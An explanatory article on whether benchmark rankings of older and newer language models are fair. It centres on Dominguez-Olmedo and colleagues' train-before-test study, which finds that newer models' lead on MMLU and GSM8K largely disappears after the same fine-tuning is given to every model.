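# Train-before-test: are older and newer language models fairly ranked on benchmarks?

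## Benchmarks, leaderboards and training on the test task

Train-before-test is a procedure for comparing language models in which an evaluator gives every model the same training on a kind of task before scoring it on that task. The usual procedure, direct evaluation, scores each model as its developer released it. Developers prepare their models to very different degrees for the kinds of question that tests contain, and newer models have generally had more of this preparation, so a newer model's higher score may reflect preparation, better underlying ability, or both. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, argued that preparation explains most of the lead that newer open models held over older ones at equal training compute.

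### How a model gets a score

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token well across trillions of tokens from the web, books and code. This produces a base model. According to Qwen's *Key Concepts*, the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models, a base model writes fluent text but may need worked examples or more training before it follows instructions. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset. Fine-tuning on instructions paired with good responses produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chat assistants.

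A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers and a scoring rule. Two benchmarks come up repeatedly below. MMLU uses four-option questions to test knowledge across many academic and professional subjects, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems that take several steps to solve. A leaderboard ranks models by their benchmark scores. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, ran the best-known leaderboard for models with public weights, and separated base models from tuned ones so that each model was compared with others of its kind.

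A base model does not reliably follow instructions, so the evaluator usually puts solved examples in the prompt. This is called a few-shot prompt, while a zero-shot prompt contains only the question. The Hugging Face leaderboard used five examples for MMLU and GSM8K. The examples do not change the model's parameters. *Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2024) uses a stricter definition, under which an evaluation is zero-shot only if the model has never seen an example of the task, even in pretraining, and a zero-shot prompt cannot guarantee this.

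The evaluator also has to decide how the model gives its answer. The table shows an invented question in the two common formats.

| | Cloze evaluation | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | Which gas do plants take from the air to make sugar? Answer: | Which gas do plants take from the air to make sugar? A. Oxygen B. Carbon dioxide C. Nitrogen D. Helium. Answer: |
| Continuations that the scorer compares | "Oxygen", "Carbon dioxide", "Nitrogen", "Helium" | "A", "B", "C", "D" |
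| Correct if the most likely one is | "Carbon dioxide" | "B" |

A model that has learned a fact can still fail a multiple-choice question about it, because it must also connect a letter with an option. Small models often cannot do this, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that they lean heavily towards "A" whatever the question. In cloze evaluation, long answers tend to have lower probabilities than short ones simply because they are longer, so scorers commonly correct for length. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) compared combinations of such settings on 26 models of 2 billion parameters each, in four languages, with a check on three larger models. Cloze gave the more useful signal for the small models, and multiple choice became more informative as performance rose. Neither format is therefore neutral for comparing weak older models with strong newer ones.

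### Pretraining compute

Newer models have often had more computing spent on them, and a comparison of training methods has to allow for that. The standard estimate of pretraining compute is

C ≈ 6 · N · D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when a token passes forward through the network, and in about four more when the training algorithm works backwards to find how the parameters should change.

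Take two models from Meta. Llama 2 70B, from July 2023, has 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ operations.

Llama 3 8B, from April 2024, has 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

The newer model is almost nine times smaller and needs much less computing to run, but its pretraining took only about 14% less.

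The formula 6ND counts a token of forum chatter the same as a token of a worked exam question, so two models with equal compute may have had very different amounts of practice on exam questions. It also leaves out compute used to prepare the data. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes using earlier Qwen models to filter pretraining text and to write some of it, and 6ND does not include that compute.

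### From a common training set to prompting

Unequal practice on the test task used to be less of a problem, because benchmarks came with their own training data. GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding datasets from 2018, is typical. *On the Comparability of Pre-trained Language Models* (Aßenmacher and Heumann, 2020) describes GLUE as having a fixed split into training, development and test portions, withheld test answers, and a public leaderboard. Its training portions ranged from 634 to 393,000 examples. Every research group had the same examples for fine-tuning its pretrained model before submitting predictions for the test questions.

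This gave models the same practice on the task but equalised little else. Pretraining corpora already differed: Google's BERT used Wikipedia and a collection of books, while the later XLNet added three large collections of web and news text. In *On "Scientific Debt" in NLP*, Nityasya, Wibowo and colleagues (2023) tested how much such differences mattered by re-examining BERT's lead of more than eight points over an earlier model, ELMo, on GLUE. BERT's novelty was a training objective that used the words on both sides of a gap. Nityasya and colleagues retrained a variant of ELMo with BERT's data, BERT's type of network and fine-tuning of the whole model. It scored 76.8, against 78.0 for a retrained BERT. Most of BERT's original lead had therefore come from its data, network and fine-tuning, and little from the objective.

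In 2020, OpenAI showed with GPT-3 that a large enough model could attempt a task from a few examples in its prompt. Few-shot prompting became the dominant way to adapt a model for a test, "arguably due to its simplicity", as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put it. Evaluators stopped providing a common training set, while developers continued to choose their own pretraining data and often didn't disclose it. Each developer now determined how much a model trained on the test task, which the benchmark's designers had previously fixed.

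### Contamination and training on the test task

Contamination is the presence of test items in a model's training data. If the question about plants and its answer appear in the pretraining text, the model may simply recall them, and everyone agrees that the resulting score is worth little. Training on the test task is broader, and whether it is acceptable is less clear. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues introduced the term for any use of knowledge about the evaluation task during training. For example, a developer might add a hundred thousand other four-option science questions to the training data, or try several mixtures of web text and keep whichever raises the MMLU score. Neither practice requires test items in the training data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues treat training on the test task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

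Li and Flanigan are more critical of one form of this practice, in which a task's training examples enter the pretraining data. They call it "task contamination" because the evaluation is then no longer zero-shot or few-shot as advertised. They tested 12 models, released between 2020 and early 2023, on 17 tasks. Models were much more likely to beat a trivial baseline (always giving the most common answer) on datasets published before the models' training data was collected than on datasets published afterwards. Li and Flanigan concede that comparing dates is an imprecise test, since other things also change with time. But they also recovered task examples from several models, which is stronger evidence. Evidently, the older models had also practiced on test tasks to some extent, so they differ from newer ones only in degree.

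### What developers did from late 2023

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues divide older models from newer ones at November 2023 because developers' technical reports began to mention such practices around then.

The most straightforward way to train on the test task is to include instruction data, meaning tasks written out with their solutions, in pretraining. Yang and colleagues say that Qwen2's pretraining included "high-quality multi-task instruction data", as earlier Qwen models' had. In *MAP-Neo* (2024), the report on an openly documented English and Chinese model, the final phase of pretraining covers about 778 billion tokens, mostly instruction data. The stated motive was to fix a fault that had spoiled the code the model wrote, and was unrelated to leaderboards. Even so, the report compares the model with other base models, including Pythia-12B, an older and larger model trained on far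 less data. MAP-Neo scores 53.7% on GSM8K, and Pythia-12B scores 3.9%.

The American institute Ai2 was more open about its aims. When it announced *OLMo 1.7–7B* in 2024, it wrote that it had been working to improve "a few key evaluation metrics, such as MMLU". It added Flan, a collection of existing language datasets rewritten as instructions, and gave it extra weight in a final training stage of 50 billion tokens. The MMLU score rose by 24 points to 52, so the previous model had scored about 28, close to the 25 expected from guessing among four options. The new model had the same 7 billion parameters and was trained on somewhat fewer tokens, so extra compute cannot explain the jump. But Ai2 also changed the data filtering, training schedule and architecture, and the announcement does not show how much of the gain came from Flan.

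Reformatting data is a closely related practice. In *Stable LM 2 1.6B Technical Report*, Bellagente, Tow and colleagues (2024) recast several raw datasets as question answering, summarisation and similar tasks, and mixed in some instruction data. Together these made up about 1% of 2 trillion tokens. They were also uneasy about where to draw the line between base and tuned models. Their tables mark Microsoft's Phi models as tuned because of the kind of data Microsoft had used, though they acknowledged that these models might only have been pretrained.

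Developers can also use benchmark results to choose their training data. Bellagente and colleagues say they trained several models on different mixtures and picked the final one by downstream scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues place Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 in this group too, though the evidence for Gemma is weaker. *Gemma* (2024) reports that its developers chose the mixture through "a series of ablations" (trial runs with one thing changed), but it doesn't say which scores they used. The developers also removed the evaluation sets from the pretraining data, which guards against contamination but not against training on the test task.

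*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that adding small amounts of good code and mathematics at the very end of pretraining raised scores on key benchmarks. Meta's developers also judged new datasets by feeding them to a half-trained model in this way. They kept the training sets of common benchmarks out of the data used at the end of the final model's pretraining. In an experiment, however, adding the GSM8K and MATH training sets improved an 8-billion-parameter model's scores by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark. Using these training sets is legitimate, but the effect is large enough that a reader of a leaderboard would want to know which developers had done the same.

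The practice has since become more systematic. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks web documents by how similar they are to more than 14,000 benchmark examples. Even the top-ranked documents are only moderately similar to the examples, so the method tailors training data to the tests largely without copying them. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) tunes the proportions of English, Chinese, code, mathematics and knowledge text to raise scores on seven benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K.

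### What a fair ranking can mean

The disputed claim is that newer base models lead older ones at equal pretraining compute, by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, mainly because they have trained more on the test task. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues base this claim on their finding that the lead disappears once every model has had the same fine-tuning. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) raises a similar concern about direct evaluation, but adds that on reasoning tasks the outcome of such fine-tuning can depend heavily on which training set the evaluator picks. People also disagree about whether a score after fine-tuning measures the right thing at all. Some of the disagreement, though, is only about which comparison people mean when they call a ranking fair.

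Someone choosing a model for immediate use wants the candidates compared as released. If a model answers multiple-choice questions well, it doesn't matter to them that it practised such questions. Direct evaluation suits this purpose as long as the real work resembles the benchmark.

Testing whether training methods have improved requires comparing models at equal compute. Developers' tables often compare models by parameter count instead, which can mislead. *Gemma* compares Gemma 7B, which scores 64.3 on MMLU, with Llama 2 7B, which scores 45.3. The sizes match, but Gemma 7B was trained on 6 trillion tokens and Llama 2 7B on 2 trillion, so Gemma 7B used three times the compute. The recency gap, written θ, is the average difference in score between newer and older models after adjusting for compute. It still includes any advantage the newer models gain from practice questions in their training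 data.

A hospital or law firm that plans to fine-tune a model on its own cases needs to know which candidate will perform best after fine-tuning. The adjusted score, a model's score after train-before-test, is meant to measure this. An evaluator can also make this comparison at equal compute, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did.

As released, the newer OLMo model scores clearly higher on MMLU than its predecessor, with slightly less pretraining compute. These direct scores don't show which model would be ahead if the older one had practised on the same questions. To find out, someone has to train both models and test them again.

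## Fifty-six base models on MMLU and GSM8K, before and after the same fine-tuning

To estimate how much of the newer models' lead comes from practice, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues scored 56 base models as released, fine-tuned them all on the same examples of the relevant kind of question, and scored them again. Retraining every model from scratch on identical data would show this too, but most developers keep their data secret, and the cost would be prohibitive.

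The researchers chose this approach because they think a ban on training models for benchmarks would be hard to enforce, since existing methods for detecting what a model has trained on work only partly. They compare the situation to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers let everyone train at altitude instead of forbidding it.

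### The models and their extra training

The models range from 70 million parameters (Pythia 70M) to 70 billion (Llama 2 70B). Their pretraining compute, estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens, runs from about 1.3 × 10²⁰ to 8.4 × 10²³ operations, a factor of more than 6,000. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues included a model only if the Hugging Face leaderboard listed it as "pretrained", its technical report mentioned no fine-tuning, and its developer had disclosed the number of training tokens. They scored the models with the leaderboard's software and settings.

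In the paper's model list, 34 models date from before November 2023, two from that month and 20 from 2024. The older and newer groups only partly overlap in compute. Six small Pythia models used less compute than any of the 2024 models. They help to show how scores rise with compute, but no newer model used a similar amount, so they have no direct comparison.

For MMLU, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained the models on an auxiliary set that comes with the benchmark. It contains about 100,000 questions, or 30 million tokens, from the training portions of other multiple-choice benchmarks, so the models practised answering multiple-choice questions without training on MMLU's own. For GSM8K, they combined two collections of mathematics problems, MetaMathQA and Orca-Math, which gave about 600,000 examples and 200 million tokens. Each model went through the relevant set three times, and the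 training could change all of its parameters.

This is very little training compared with what the models had already had. Three passes through the multiple-choice set come to 90 million tokens, or 0.03% of the 300 billion tokens in Pythia's pretraining, and the mathematics set comes to 0.2%. But fine-tuning all the models took about 10,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, while running the benchmarks took about 400. In the first version of the paper, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that not every evaluator can afford this, and that for many tasks suitable training data may be expensive or may not exist. They have put fine-tuned models online, which spares others some of the work. The collection, *Training on the test task models* on Hugging Face, has 56 items, half of the 112 needed for two versions of every model.

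If one model has already seen a million practice questions and another has seen none, the first has still had far more practice after both train on the same additional 100,000. The procedure therefore works only if practice has diminishing returns and the shared set is large enough that more of it would hardly help any model. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this saturation, and they take the older models catching up as some evidence for it. This is reasonable, because too small a set would have left the newer models with part of their lead.

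### The regression

A straight comparison of average scores would mix up the effect of a model's date with the effect of its compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues separate them by fitting this equation to the 56 scores on each benchmark:

A = α · max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | The model's accuracy, from 0 to 1 |
| C | Its pretraining compute; with logarithms to base 10, log C goes up by 1 for each tenfold increase |
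| c_e | The value of log C at which scores start to rise above chance |
| α | The gain in accuracy for each tenfold increase in compute beyond that point |
| N | 1 if the model dates from after November 2023, otherwise 0 (not the number of parameters, as in 6ND) |
| θ | The recency gap |
| r | The accuracy expected from guessing: 0.25 on MMLU, and roughly 0 on GSM8K, where the model has to write out the answer |
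| ε | The part of the model's score that the other terms do not explain |

Suppose that α is 0.20 and c_e is 22, which are invented values, and that θ is 0.073. An older model with 10²³ operations of pretraining would have an expected MMLU score of

0.20 × (23 − 22) + 0.25 = 0.45.

A newer model with the same compute would have an expected score of 0.45 + 0.073 = 0.523. To make up the 0.073 with compute alone, the older model would need 0.073 / 0.20 = 0.365 more units of log C, or about 2.3 times as much compute. An older model with 10²¹ operations falls below the threshold, so the first term is zero and the expected score is 0.25, the same as guessing.

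The fitting procedure picks the values of α, c_e and θ that bring the equation closest to the real scores. Both groups share one slope and one threshold, so θ can only raise or lower the predicted scores of all newer models by the same amount. If newer models gained more than older ones from each additional unit of compute, θ would reflect only an average of that difference.

Models from one family also tend to resemble each other. The five Qwen 1.5 models, for instance, come from one developer and differ mainly in size, so counting them as five independent observations would make the results look more certain than they are. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore clustered the models by family when they tested whether θ differed significantly from zero.

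### The gap before and after fine-tuning

| | θ, direct evaluation | θ, after fine-tuning | R², direct evaluation | R², after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.073 | −0.005 | 0.943 | 0.989 |
| GSM8K | 0.191 | 0.005 in size | 0.901 | 0.958 |

In direct evaluation both gaps were statistically significant. After the shared fine-tuning, each gap was about half a point and no longer significant.

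R² is the share of the variation in scores that the equation accounts for, with 1 as a perfect fit. It rose on both benchmarks. After the same fine-tuning, compute predicted the MMLU scores almost completely, and the models' dates added almost nothing. On their project page, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues write that new and old models then "have the same scaling law". This is close to literally true for MMLU but slightly too strong for GSM8K, where the scores scatter more and the estimate of θ is less precise.

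The gap closed because the older models improved. Many of them had scored no better than guessing before fine-tuning and gained ten points or more, while the newer models generally gained little. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues infer that the newer models had already trained on a lot of similar material, which fits what those models' developers reported about instruction data in pretraining.

The first version of the paper, from July 2024, covered 53 models. In it, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found direct gaps of 0.068 on MMLU and 0.168 on GSM8K. The later version added three Qwen2 models, whose pretraining included instruction data, and its direct gaps were somewhat larger. The adjusted gaps were close to zero in both versions.

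### Learning rates

Fine-tuning can damage a model. If it damaged the newer models more than the older ones, the gap could also close without the older models meaningfully catching up.

At first, some newer models did score worse after fine-tuning than before. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues began with a learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes a model's parameters, of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for models under 10 billion parameters and a tenth of that for larger ones. The models that got worse were the Qwen2 models, Gemma 7B, OLMo 7B, OLMo 1.7 7B and Llama 3 8B, all trained at the higher rate. They were switched to the lower rate, so "the same training" here means the same data and the same number of passes, but not always the same learning rate.

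To check whether the remaining settings still favoured the older models, they then fine-tuned on the multiple-choice set at five learning rates, from 6 × 10⁻⁷ to 6 × 10⁻⁵. The older models kept their original rates, while each newer model got the rate that gave it the highest MMLU score. This moved θ from −0.005 to 0.005, so the newer models went from half a point behind to half a point ahead, and the difference was still not significant.

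The check is demanding because picking the best of five runs by test score gives the newer models a small unearned advantage. It suggests that a poor choice of learning rate is unlikely to have produced the MMLU result. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did not repeat the check for GSM8K, where the original gap was much larger. They also did not tune other settings, citing the cost and their finding that the learning rate mattered by far the most.

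Anyone who uses the procedure with a single fixed learning rate could easily mistake a model that needs a lower rate for a worse model.

### Other dates, and a split by language

The November 2023 cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the analysis with cutoffs two months earlier and two months later. They also compared models trained mainly on English with models trained on both English and Chinese, regardless of date. The adjusted columns in the table give the size of the gap, whichever group is ahead.

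| Comparison | MMLU, direct | MMLU, adjusted | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before or after September 2023 | 0.074 | 0.014 | 0.158 | 0.005 |
| Before or after November 2023 | 0.073 | 0.005 | 0.191 | 0.005 |
| Before or after January 2024 | 0.056 | 0.011 | 0.146 | 0.009 |
| English or English and Chinese | 0.092 | 0.009 | 0.125 | 0.011 |

The exact cutoff month evidently matters little. The gap before fine-tuning varies by a few points depending on the month, and after fine-tuning it never exceeds 1.5 points.

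The bilingual models led the mainly English ones by 9 points on MMLU, more than the newer models led the older ones. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues see the comparison by language as a useful robustness check because it groups the models differently from the split by date. Baichuan, Skywork and the first InternLM models are older but bilingual, while Gemma, Llama 3 and OLMo are newer but mainly English.

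Still, the two splits overlap a good deal, because more than half of the newer models are bilingual. Part of the apparent effect of date in the direct scores may reflect which developers were adding practice material, as several of the Chinese ones openly did. This suggests that "newer" is only a rough label for "more practised", and that an older model from one developer could have had more practice than a newer one from another. It doesn't weaken the argument that practice explains the gap.

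### Three families on one trend

The effect is easiest to see in individual model families. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues picked three whose pretraining data probably contained very different amounts of task material. Pythia's developers trained it on the Pile, a collection of curated datasets that is unlikely to contain much. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on web text, which probably contains more. Alibaba deliberately included instruction data in Qwen 1.5's pretraining.

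In direct evaluation, Qwen 1.5 looked like the best family by far, scoring higher than the other two for the same compute. No Pythia model did better than guessing, so a reader of the leaderboard could have concluded that making Pythia larger was pointless. After fine-tuning, scores in all three families rose with compute along much the same trend.

Pythia 12B and Qwen 1.5 1.8B had similar amounts of pretraining compute, about 2.2 × 10²² and 2.6 × 10²² operations. The adjusted trend suggests that Pythia had learned about as much that was useful for these tests as Qwen, but had not learned how to answer them. Qwen's much higher direct scores may therefore not mean that Alibaba used its compute much more effectively.

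However, Pythia and Llama 2 can't be compared at equal compute. The largest Pythia model used 2.2 × 10²² operations and the smallest Llama 2 model used 8.4 × 10²², nearly four times as many. Only Qwen 1.5 overlaps with both. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also judged the three trends from a plot and did not estimate a separate gap for each family. The evidence is good that Qwen 1.5's apparent advantage shrank greatly, but it is weaker on whether a smaller difference between the families remains.

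If they are right, the result also affects how developers judge pretraining data. Researchers often call a dataset high quality when models trained on it do well on benchmarks, and by that standard many consider the Pile worse than filtered web text. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that a major reason may be that the "higher quality" datasets contain more material resembling the benchmarks, but they did not test this explanation.

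### Rankings and the apparent rate of progress

Fine-tuning also changed the order of the models. On MMLU, a model moved by 4.8 places on average, and one moved by 16.

Shuffling 56 models at random would move each by about 19 places on average. The MMLU ranking therefore kept its broad order, as one would expect when models with thousands of times more compute rank at the top both before and after. But people usually use a leaderboard to choose between models of similar strength, rather than to find out whether a 70-billion-parameter model beats a 70-million-parameter one, and a shift of five places can easily reverse that choice. Some of the movement must also be noise, because models with nearly equal scores can swap places for trivial reasons.

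Developers who want to know how fast the field is advancing may care more about the best models than the average. To compare the best models, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues plotted the highest score that any model achieved with a given amount of compute or less. They plotted this frontier once for the older models and once for all 56, then measured the area between the two curves.

| | Area between the frontiers, direct | After fine-tuning |
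|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| GSM8K | 0.42 | 0.08 |

A steady lead of 9 points between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would produce an area of 0.18, counting each tenfold increase in compute as one unit of width. After fine-tuning, the equivalent lead is 1.5 points. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues describe the reduction as sixfold, which is right for MMLU, but it is closer to fivefold for GSM8K.

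Even the small area that remains probably overstates the progress. The frontier for all models includes the older ones, so it can never lie below the older models' own frontier. Newer models therefore can't reduce the area, and a single one that does well by luck increases it. The area could be 0.03 even if the recency gap were zero.

The newer models may still be better to use, because a comparison at equal pretraining compute doesn't account for their being cheaper to run. Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B, which used similar pretraining compute but costs far more to run and fine-tune. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this noteworthy because Meta trained the smaller model on far more data than the Chinchilla scaling laws recommend for its size. Those laws describe how to divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters and data, and they imply that the smaller model's performance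 should have suffered.

### Emergence

The term c_e in the regression represents emergence. On some benchmarks, models score no better than chance until they reach a certain scale, and then improve quickly. Emergence has drawn attention beyond leaderboards because it makes a larger model's abilities difficult to forecast from tests on small ones.

Both MMLU and GSM8K showed this pattern in direct evaluation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues scored the older models at several points during fine-tuning and re-estimated the threshold each time. They also fitted a straight line, with no flat section, to accuracy against log C and recorded its R².

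| Examples seen in fine-tuning | MMLU threshold (operations) | MMLU straight-line R² | GSM8K threshold (operations) | GSM8K straight-line R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 | 2.2 × 10²² | 0.52 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 | – | – |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 | 9.1 × 10²¹ | 0.67 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 0.78 |
| 320,000 | – | – | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 0.86 |

On MMLU, the threshold fell by a factor of 23, from roughly the scale of Pythia 6.9B to that of Pythia 410M. This took 64,000 examples, less than one pass through the fine-tuning set. A similar effect on GSM8K took more fine-tuning, perhaps because working through a mathematics problem is harder to learn than answering with a letter.

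The table's two kinds of measurement, R² and the threshold, reflect the same change. Before fine-tuning, the plot stays flat for a long stretch and then climbs, whereas afterwards it climbs over most of its length. A straight line fits badly when half the models score at chance, so R² is bound to rise as the threshold moves down and fewer models lie below it.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo offered a rival explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* As Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues summarise it, the three argued that emergence is mostly a product of metrics such as accuracy, which count an answer as either right or wrong. For example, if an answer consists of five tokens, it might count only if all five are correct. If the chance of getting each token right then improves steadily from 50% to 90%, the chance of a correct answer rises from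 3% to 59%, and most of that rise comes late.

The remedy they proposed was a metric that gives partial credit, such as the Brier score. It adds up the squared differences between the probabilities that a model gives to the options and the ideal values, which are 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. Lower is better. Imagine a question whose answer is B, and a small model that gives A a probability of 0.70 and the other three options 0.10 each. Its Brier score is

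0.70² + (1 − 0.10)² + 0.10² + 0.10² = 1.32.

A somewhat better model gives A 0.50, B 0.40, and C and D 0.05 each, for a Brier score of 0.615. Both models are wrong by accuracy, but the better one has a better Brier score. If emergence on MMLU came only from all-or-nothing scoring, it should fade under the Brier score.

When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues plotted Brier scores for MMLU, the sharp improvement between about 10²² and 10²³ operations was still there. They found the same on ARC (school science questions) and HellaSwag (everyday common sense) when they presented the questions in multiple-choice form. With cloze evaluation, neither ARC nor HellaSwag showed emergence, even though the metric was ordinary accuracy. So the jump on these tests depended on the question format, and switching to the Brier score did not remove it.

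This is strong evidence that the metric doesn't fully explain the jump in accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but both accounts can be partly right. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite other researchers' finding that the probability of the correct answer often improves smoothly even where accuracy jumps. In the first version of the paper, they also allowed that more complex changes to the metric might remove the jump on multiple-choice tests. They did not deny that emergence can be real for a fixed dataset and metric.

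*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) similarly supports the idea that a model can hold a fact before it can use it in a multiple-choice test. It tracks when facts become retrievable in different formats during pretraining. Completing a sentence worked from 70,000 training steps, answering an open question from 85,000, and multiple choice from 99,000. Judging whether a statement is true came last, late in pretraining. The delay between completion and multiple choice is modest, at about 40% more training, and is hard to compare with a 23-fold difference in compute between separate models. Learning a format also did not make every stored fact retrievable through it. Among the facts tested that had already appeared in some other format, 72.3% became retrievable through multiple choice by the expected step, but only 31.9% through completion.

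If fine-tuning on a task lowers the scale at which an ability emerges, fine-tuned small models might help predict what larger ones will do. Charlie Snell and colleagues explored this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, Snell's group also found that more fine-tuning on the task shifts the point of emergence to smaller scales. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues were more interested in whether comparisons between existing models are fair than in prediction.

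The smooth trend describes models that have all had the same specialised training, so extending it predicts only how a larger model will score after that training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recognise this and describe the results as scaling laws for specialist models, which they think may be the more useful kind in areas such as legal annotation or safety. A developer who wants to know how its next general-purpose model will score as released still has to work out where the jump in scores will come, which depends on how much practice the pretraining data contains.

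## Recreating the gap with older models and reworded questions

The newer models' lead disappeared once all 56 models had the same fine-tuning, as one would expect if practice had caused the lead. But fine-tuning might level models for some other reason, such as limiting them all to what the fine-tuning data can teach. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore tried to produce the gap. They gave copies of older models extra practice in one experiment and changed only the format of the questions in another.

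### Older models with and without practice

The practice experiment used only the 34 models from before November 2023. The unmodified models were the control group. For the treatment group, the researchers fine-tuned copies for one pass through the practice data, which was the multiple-choice set for MMLU and the mathematics problems for GSM8K. They copied only models pretrained with at least 7 × 10²¹ operations, the compute used for the smallest newer model. This excluded the six smallest Pythia models, so the two groups overlapped in compute much as the real older and newer models do.

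They then fitted the same regression, replacing the date variable with one for practice, so θ measured the average lead of the practised copies.

| | Newer over older models | Practised over unpractised older models | The same two groups after further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.073 | 0.086 | 0.006 in size |
| GSM8K | 0.191 | 0.223 | 0.006 in size |

One pass of fine-tuning gave the copies a slightly larger lead than the newer models had. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had expected this, because every copy had been trained for the task while some newer models may not have been. When they fine-tuned both groups further, the difference fell to about half a point and was no longer significant.

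The check is useful because the researchers knew what caused this lead. If their method had failed to remove it, there would be little reason to trust it on the real newer models, whose training data is mostly secret. But this was an easy case, because the copies had been trained on the same examples that every model then received, whereas real developers chose their own material and sometimes used far more of it.

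The experiment shows only that practice can produce a gap of the right size. Better filtering of web text could in principle also have given the newer models seven points on MMLU. But it is harder to see why an advantage from better filtering would vanish after training on 90 million tokens of multiple-choice questions.

### Telling newer models from practised older ones

If newer models are much like older ones with added practice, the two should be hard to tell apart by their scores. To test this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a model was newer or older from its pretraining compute and benchmark accuracy. They then replaced the older models' scores with their scores after 64,000 practice examples and retrained the classifier.

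The classifier was XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees. The researchers tested it on one model at a time, after training it on all the others. They reported balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on older and newer models, so always answering "older" would score 50%.

| Classifier's task | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Older or newer? | 64.6% | 73.9% |
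| Practised older or newer? | 52.2% | 52.5% |

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that practised older models are "indistinguishable" from newer ones in performance for their compute. The results fit that conclusion but don't establish it. With 56 models at most, the standard error of the classifier's accuracy is roughly seven points. Its 64.6% on MMLU before the older models had practised is therefore only about two standard errors above guessing, so it was not good at recognising newer models to begin with. The fall in its accuracy on GSM8K is more convincing evidence.

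A classifier's accuracy also gives only a lower bound on how different two groups are. If its accuracy is a, the total variation distance between the groups (0 if they are identical, 1 if they do not overlap) is at least 2a − 1. For GSM8K this lower bound fell from 0.48 to 0.05, but the true distance could still be well above 0.05 because a classifier trained on so few examples can easily miss a real difference.

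### The same questions in two formats

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues varied the question format to find out what the newer models had become better at. ARC Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science test, and HellaSwag both offer four possible answers, but the Hugging Face leaderboard scored them by cloze evaluation. The researchers scored the models this way, then rewrote the same questions in the style of MMLU, with lettered options. They also scored MMLU by cloze evaluation.

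| Size of θ | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.001 | 0.120 | 0.014 |
| HellaSwag | 0.012 | 0.114 | 0.009 |
| MMLU | 0.008 | 0.068 | 0.005 |

(The multiple-choice gap for MMLU in this comparison is 0.068, as in the first version of the paper, and not the later 0.073.)

Only the multiple-choice gaps before fine-tuning were significant. With the same models and the same facts tested, the newer models' lead on ARC rose from nothing to 12 points when the answer options had letters. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues infer that the usual MMLU score mixes knowledge with skill at multiple choice, and that newer models do not necessarily "know more".

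The fine-tuning in the last column used the practice questions that come with MMLU, which are mainly reading comprehension according to *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*. In HellaSwag, models choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. This has little to do with reading comprehension or academic knowledge, yet the gap closed there too. So the practice material had to resemble the task, but it didn't need to cover the same subject matter as the test.

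A single training run shows the same separation between knowledge and format. In *OLMES*, a proposed standard for evaluating language models, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tracked MMLU scores while Ai2 trained its newer 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Early on, the model scored at chance on multiple choice, but its cloze scores were already useful. After about 400 billion tokens it began to learn the lettered format, and multiple choice soon became the better measure.

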